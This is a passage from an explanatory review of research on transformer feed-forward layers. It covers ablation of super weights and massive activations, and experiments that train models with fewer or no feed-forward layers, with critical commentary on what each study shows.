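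These activations can depend on a single weight. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traced them to individual weights in the second matrix of early feed-forward layers. Each such weight determines how much one neuron adds to one entry of the residual stream. Setting one of them to zero in Llama-7B lowered average accuracy from about 70% to 35% and raised perplexity more than 100-fold. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some of them larger than this one, lowered accuracy by no more than a few percentage points.

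Removing that weight ruins performance on other tasks as well as on questions about capital cities, so testing only those questions could wrongly suggest that it stores geographical knowledge. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight and put back the large activation it normally produces, the model regained only about 42% of the lost accuracy. The weight therefore does something besides produce that activation. Removing the weight also made the model give much more probability to common words such as "the".

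Sun and colleagues found that massive activations draw attention towards the tokens where they occur. The attention heads then add a nearly constant vector to the residual stream, which acts like a built-in offset. When the researchers trained a version of GPT-2 with such an offset in its attention layers, it did not develop massive activations. This suggests that retraining can replace their function, even though zeroing them in a finished model is catastrophic. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that a model might need to direct attention to the first token because this prevents heads from mixing too much information between the other tokens. Their explanation concerns the attention pattern, and massive activations are one way to produce it.

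The results also affect how to interpret the severe damage from deleting early layers, because deleting an early feed-forward layer can remove both a constant that the whole model depends on and anything the layer computes about the particular text.

### Checks for each error

A researcher can detect damage from the inserted value by repeating an ablation with different replacements. If zero ablation has a large effect and mean ablation has almost none, the component mainly supplied something constant across the reference inputs. Averaging over a broader set of texts then tests whether it is constant in general or only on the task being studied. If the effect persists under mean ablation, optimal ablation gives an upper limit on how much of it comes from lost information, at least for replacements that don't depend on the input. Studies that compare components or circuits need to use the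 same replacement throughout, as *Circuit Condensation* does when it compares circuit sizes.

To check for rescaling, Rushing and Nanda recommend keeping the normalization scale at its intact value or avoiding zero ablation. Running the ablation with and without the fixed scale shows how much of the apparent compensation comes from rescaling. Token rankings provide another check. If a token drops below another when the scale and all later components are held fixed, but ranks above it again when they are allowed to change, the final rescaling can't be the only cause of the recovery.

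A large effect on one task is better evidence of a component's role if the same ablation does little elsewhere. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested for effects elsewhere by removing the name-movers together with eight other heads and measuring how much the model's predictions on unrelated text changed, using a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. The change was 0.09 for the known backups, 0.14 for the eight heads that co-ablation selected and 0.47 for eight that a gradient method selected. The heads selected by the gradient method may have looked important partly because removing them disrupts the model in general.

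## Training models without some or all feed-forward layers

Ablation can show that the rest of a trained model can't replace a component, but not whether it could have learned to. To find that out, researchers train a new model without the component from the start, so that the other weights can adapt to its absence.

If a model trained without feed-forward layers performs well, the task can be learned without them. This doesn't show what those layers do in a model that has them, because the two models may solve the task in different ways. If the model without them performs worse, the reason may just be that it has far fewer parameters. Researchers can control for this by widening the remaining layers or adding more of them until the two models are the same size.

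### Moving feed-forward layers to the middle

Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, removed the feed-forward layers from some positions and widened the rest to keep the total number of parameters the same. They used the Llama design and trained every version from scratch. The standard models had 285 million parameters in 12 layers, 570 million in 24 layers, and 570 million in 40 layers. For each of these, they kept feed-forward layers in 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the layers, placing them consecutively at the start, in the middle or at the end. For example, the 12-layer model with feed-forward layers in the middle 70% has none in layers 1, 2, 11 and 12, and has 6,721 neurons instead of 4,480 in each of the other eight.

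Concentrating the feed-forward weights in 10% or 30% of the layers usually made the model worse than the standard design, even though both had the same number of parameters. Spreading them over 70% or 90% of the layers usually made it slightly better. The table gives the average improvement over the standard model across several benchmarks, as a percentage of the standard model's score. The researchers trained only the three 70% arrangements at the largest size.

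| Standard model | Middle 70% | Best other arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 285M, 12 layers | +3.78 | +4.72 (last 90%) |
| 570M, 24 layers | +1.81 | +1.34 (last 90%) |
| 570M, 40 layers | +3.36 | +3.41 (first 90%) |
| 1.2B, 40 layers | +1.29 | +0.69 (first 70%) |

The middle 70% arrangement beat the standard model every time, but it wasn't always the best arrangement. The gains were small in absolute terms. On a test of factual questions, the 1.2-billion-parameter model's accuracy improved by 3.06%, or about 0.6 percentage points over a baseline of 19.6%.

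Longer training supports the result at 285 million parameters and weakens it at 1.2 billion. Ikeda and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a different learning-rate schedule and up to eight times as much text. In the smaller model, the advantage of the middle 70% stayed between 3.1% and 4.3%. In the larger one, it was −0.70% after 26 billion tokens, +0.09% after 52 billion and +0.04% after 104 billion. The original 1.2-billion-parameter run used 23 billion tokens, so a different schedule and only 3 billion more tokens were enough to shift the average advantage by two percentage points. An advantage of about 1% from a single training run could easily be chance.

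The largest model had no feed-forward layers in its first six and last six layers, and it performed about as well as the standard design.

The researchers also calculated an importance score for each position. When an arrangement did worse than the standard model, they divided the drop in performance equally among the layers without feed-forward parts. They then averaged each layer's share over all the arrangements in which it had none. Middle layers scored highest and the outermost ones lowest, but the experiment's design favours this result. No arrangement removed feed-forward layers from the middle while keeping them at both ends. A layer near the centre lost its feed-forward part only in arrangements where about half the other layers or more also lost theirs, whereas the outermost layers also lost theirs in the mild 90% arrangements. So the scores don't show how a model would do with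 feed-forward layers only at the two ends.

### Costly to delete, cheap to leave out

Ikeda and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward layers at the start and end of a model may be redundant, and that those in the middle can take over their function. Yet in models that are already trained, deleting feed-forward layers does the most harm at the start and end.

Both findings can be true because later layers learn during training to work with the vectors they receive. A model trained without the first feed-forward layer can adjust to its absence, but deleting that layer from a finished model gives the later layers vectors unlike any they received in training. The adjustment might be small in Pythia, where the first feed-forward layer's output depends only on the current token, because a model trained without the layer could in principle store much the same information in its embedding table.

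According to Oskin, the bottom two layers of his GPT-2-style model move information about the input token out of the directions that represent tokens at the output, and the top layer writes the answer into those directions. Deleting the layers at either end breaks this arrangement, because the middle layers and the unembedding matrix take different kinds of vectors as input. But training produced the arrangement, and with fewer feed-forward layers it could have put the two conversions elsewhere. This is an inference from how the model works, since neither study tracked the conversions in a retrained model.

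The evidence shows only that a model can learn to do without these layers when its middle layers are wider. Calling them "redundant" is therefore misleading if it suggests that they do nothing in a standard model.

### Earlier attempts to remove all of them

A well-known theoretical result seems to rule out transformers made only of attention. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that stacked attention layers make the vectors at different positions more and more alike, until they are all the same. The matrix of token vectors then has rank one, so they call this rank collapse. Let $r_\ell$ measure how much the vectors still differ after layer $\ell$. In simplified form, their bound is

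$$r_{\ell+1} \le c\, r_\ell^{\,3}$$

where $c$ depends on the size of the weights and the number of heads. The differences enter three times. Attention scores compare pairs of vectors, so if all the vectors are nearly the same, a head gives nearly the same mixture at every position. The mixture is also a mixture of vectors that differ little to begin with. With $c = 1$ and a starting value of 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125, then 0.002, then less than 0.00000001.

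Adding a feed-forward layer after each attention layer multiplies $c$ by the largest factor by which the layer can magnify differences. If that factor is 3, the same three steps give 0.375, 0.158 and 0.012, so feed-forward layers slow the collapse. The residual stream prevents it by letting the original differences between tokens pass through the network unchanged. Dong and colleagues say that skip connections, their term for the residual stream, matter more than feed-forward layers. Because their theorem leaves out the residual stream, it is not evidence that a model with one needs feed-forward layers.

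Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, had already trained language models without separate feed-forward layers. They gave each attention head $N$ extra vectors to attend to, which were the same for every text. The head's output became, apart from a term for position,

$$y = \sum_{j} a_j v_j + \sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i m_i, \qquad \sum_j a_j + \sum_i b_i = 1$$

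where the $v_j$ come from the text, the $m_i$ are the learned extra vectors, and $a_j$ and $b_i$ are attention weights. The second sum closely resembles the key-value description of a feed-forward layer. On a standard test of predicting Wikipedia text character by character, this model with 114 million parameters equalled the team's earlier transformer with 209 million.

Without the extra vectors, the same model performed poorly, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues took as a sign of how important feed-forward layers are. However, removing the vectors also removed about two-thirds of the parameters, leaving 38 million. We can't tell from this comparison whether the model performed worse because it lost this kind of computation or just because it had fewer parameters.

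In *One Wide Feedforward is All You Need*, Pires, Lopes and colleagues (2023) trained machine translation models with fewer feed-forward layers or with one feed-forward layer shared by several transformer layers. Their standard model had six encoder layers, which read the source sentence, and six decoder layers, which wrote the translation. They scored English-to-German translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

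| Feed-forward layers | Parameters | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Separate one in every layer | 228M | 35.6 |
| None in the decoder | 178M | 35.2 |
| None in the encoder | 178M | 34.7 |
| None anywhere | 127M | 33.5 |
| One shared by the encoder, none in the decoder | 136M | 35.3 |
| The same, 12 times as wide | 228M | 36.5 |

The wide shared layer did better than twelve separate ones with the same total number of weights. This is evidence that the model doesn't need a different feed-forward layer at each depth, but every encoder layer still applies the shared weights, so each source token gets twelve times as much feed-forward computation as it would with separate layers. In a decoder-only model, which is closer to a modern language model, one wide layer shared by all 12 layers scored 36.1 against 35.8, which was not a statistically significant difference. When Pires and colleagues removed every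 feed-forward layer and did not replace the weights, the score fell by 2.1 points, but again we can't separate the effect of the missing layers from that of the smaller model.

In *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (2025), Wang, Lu and colleagues derived an attention-only transformer from a theory in which each layer removes noise from the token vectors. They report that its performance comes close to GPT-2's on language tasks. They ran the experiments to support the theory and did not try to maximize performance.

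### Equal depth, equal computation or equal size

Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, tried to separate these effects. They compared a 20-layer attention-only model with three standard models, each matched to it in one respect. They trained all four on 105 billion tokens from a synthetic collection of questions, written-out reasoning and answers, and tuned the learning rate separately for the attention-only and standard designs.

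| Model | Layers | Parameters | Computation per token | Loss | Lead over attention-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-only | 20 | 24M | 0.40 | 2.069 | |
| Standard, equal depth | 20 | 87M | 0.72 | 1.598 | 0.470 |
| Standard, equal computation | 9 | 43M | 0.39 | 1.806 | 0.263 |
| Standard, equal parameters | 4 | 24M | 0.20 | 2.065 | 0.006 |

(Computation is in billions of arithmetic operations during training. The 0.006 is the average difference between two pairs of runs that used the same random seed, so it differs slightly from the difference between the losses shown.)

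For the equal-depth comparison, Ndubuaku and colleagues trained both models from scratch, one with feed-forward layers and one without. They describe this as deleting the layers "in place", but they did not cut them out of a finished 20-layer model, as in the deletion experiments. The 0.47 increase in loss is therefore the effect of training without the layers and putting nothing in their place. The attention-only model's perplexity is about 60% higher at equal depth, 30% higher at equal computation and 0.6% higher at equal size.

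An attention-only model does much worse when nothing replaces the feed-forward parameters, as Sukhbaatar's team found in 2019 and Pires's team in 2023. But the sequence shows that putting those parameters into extra attention layers recovers most of the lost performance, even with no persistent vectors or shared feed-forward layer to replace the missing ones. This largely settles the question the earlier experiments left open. At this size, the number of parameters matters far more than whether they are in feed-forward layers.

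Feed-forward layers are still useful because they save computation. At equal size, the attention-only model needs about twice as much computation per token, because each of its 20 layers has to compare every token with the earlier ones. For a developer with a fixed amount of computation, the relevant gap is 0.26, which clearly favors the standard design.

The equal-size comparison may also favor the attention-only model. The researchers tried several depths for that model at a fixed parameter count and found that 20 layers worked best. They report no similar search for the standard model, which had only four layers. A narrower, deeper version might have done better. At the smallest size they tested, the standard model had two layers and did worse than the attention-only model by 0.045, which they attribute to its lack of depth.

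The study also shows how far the rank-collapse theorem is from practice. Attention-only models with 48 layers trained successfully, and in the 20-layer model the token vectors still used many independent directions at every depth (an effective rank of at least 173 out of a possible 512). Removing the residual connections raised the loss from 2.13 to 2.88 in a shorter run, which is consistent with the finding by Dong's team that these connections prevent collapse. The models also needed to normalize the vectors that determine their attention weights. Without this step, training failed altogether at the chosen learning rate.

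### Where the remaining gap lies

Each document in the synthetic collection consists of a question, a passage of reasoning and an answer. Ndubuaku and colleagues measured the gap between models of equal size separately for each part. A positive gap means the standard model did better.

| Training tokens | Question | Reasoning | Answer | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 billion | +0.052 | +0.008 | +0.011 | +0.011 |
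| 105 billion | +0.038 | −0.004 | −0.007 | −0.0025 |

The attention-only model is weakest on questions, which come first, so the model has little earlier text to use. The researchers conclude that feed-forward layers help most when the model has to rely on knowledge in its weights and can't copy or combine earlier text.

There is a mathematical reason to expect trouble with short contexts. If the text so far is a single token, attention has nothing to choose between and gives that token a weight of one. Each layer of the attention-only model then computes

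$$x_{\ell+1} = \left(I + \frac{B_\ell}{\rho_\ell}\right) x_\ell$$

where $B_\ell$ is a fixed matrix and $\rho_\ell$ is the scale of the current vector. Apart from that one number per layer, the whole network is linear, however deep it is. A feed-forward layer can apply a nonlinear function to a single token, but an attention-only model needs other tokens to do anything comparable. Its deficit on questions could therefore come from this limit on computation as well as from a lack of stored knowledge, and the measurements don't separate the two.

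The table is weaker evidence than it may seem that the gap is concentrated in questions. Questions make up only 5.8% of the tokens in the sample. After 31 billion training tokens, they account for about a quarter of the total gap, and reasoning and answers account for the rest. The gap is confined to questions only after 105 billion training tokens. Nearly all the documents in this sample had also been in the training data, which is why the overall gap at 105 billion tokens has the opposite sign from the +0.006 on new documents.

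By 105 billion tokens, the attention-only model was slightly ahead even on answers that require memorization, so attention weights can evidently memorize training text too. This contradicted the researchers' prediction that the gap would be largest on those answers, as we would expect if models store facts in feed-forward layers.

They then revised their explanation and recorded a new prediction before testing it. They expected a gap between 0.02 and 0.05 on ordinary web text, which should depend more on knowledge and less on the preceding context. They trained a new pair of models on educational web pages and measured 0.040. This is a success for the revised explanation, but the 0.040 should be compared with 0.019 rather than 0.006, because the web models trained on 31.5 billion tokens and the gap on new synthetic documents was still 0.019 at about that point. Changing the text roughly doubled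 the gap. The bottom of the predicted range was also about the same as the gap they already knew, so only a result well above 0.02 would have favoured the new explanation. The test also used only one pair of runs.

Benchmark results were mixed. On SciQ, where each science question comes with a passage that contains the answer, the attention-only model scored 74.2% and the standard model of equal size scored 66.1%. On LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage, they scored 11.1% and 13.4%. Ndubuaku and colleagues treat LAMBADA as a test of recall for models trained on synthetic text, but the 87-million-parameter standard model, which had by far the lowest loss, also scored only 11.1%. Among models trained on web pages the order reversed, with 20.3% for attention-only and 18.1% for the standard design. They explain that these models can work out the word from the passage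 alone, so the task no longer tests recall. That may be right, but the explanation is hard to refute because they reclassified the task after seeing which model won.

They also looked for signs of where the stored information goes by tracking each weight matrix's stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions the matrix uses strongly. In standard models, stable rank kept rising for most of training in the matrix that produces a feed-forward layer's output, while in attention-only models it did so in the matrix that produces the attention output. This fits with attention taking over the storage, though stable rank doesn't measure whether a matrix contains facts.

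### The unstable run and the limits of scale

The 0.006 figure comes from two of three pairs of runs. In those two, the standard model's loss was lower by 0.0055 and 0.0054. In the third, the standard model's training became unstable in about the last 800 of 100,000 steps, and its final loss was 0.049 higher than the attention-only model's. If we include that pair, the attention-only models are better on average. The researchers report both versions and base their conclusion on the two clean pairs, which seems reasonable because the failed run had stayed within 0.002 of another standard run until step 99,000. Still, two pairs are very few for a difference this small. The three attention-only runs varied by about 0.003, although repeating a run with the same seed and an equivalent form of normalization changed the loss by only 0.0015.

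The gap also shrank with more training. At equal size it was 0.046 after 5 billion tokens, 0.019 after 30 billion and 0.0055 after 105 billion. The 0.046 figure compares each design under whichever training algorithm suited it better; with the same algorithm for both, the gap at 5 billion tokens was 0.029. By the end, the 24-million-parameter models had been trained on more than 4,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 in Ikeda's main experiments. The attention-only design may need more training to catch up. Or both models may have been approaching the limit of what 24 million parameters can hold, in which case the small gap would be weak evidence about larger models, which are rarely trained on so many tokens per parameter.

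Tests at other sizes used 31.5 billion tokens. The gap stayed near 0.02 for models with 16 million to 57 million parameters outside the embeddings. No model in the study had more than 87 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and every model scored close to chance on MMLU and several other benchmarks. The experiments therefore can't show whether attention alone would be enough for the abilities those benchmarks measure.

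All eight authors list their affiliation as Cactus Compute, a company. They recommend attention-only models for devices where memory limits the number of parameters, so the question has commercial relevance. The work is easier to trust than many company reports because they fixed eight predictions in advance, acknowledge that two failed, and provide the code, training logs and saved models. They note that their explanation predicts a wider gap in larger models trained on text that demands more stored knowledge, and they name testing this as the next experiment.
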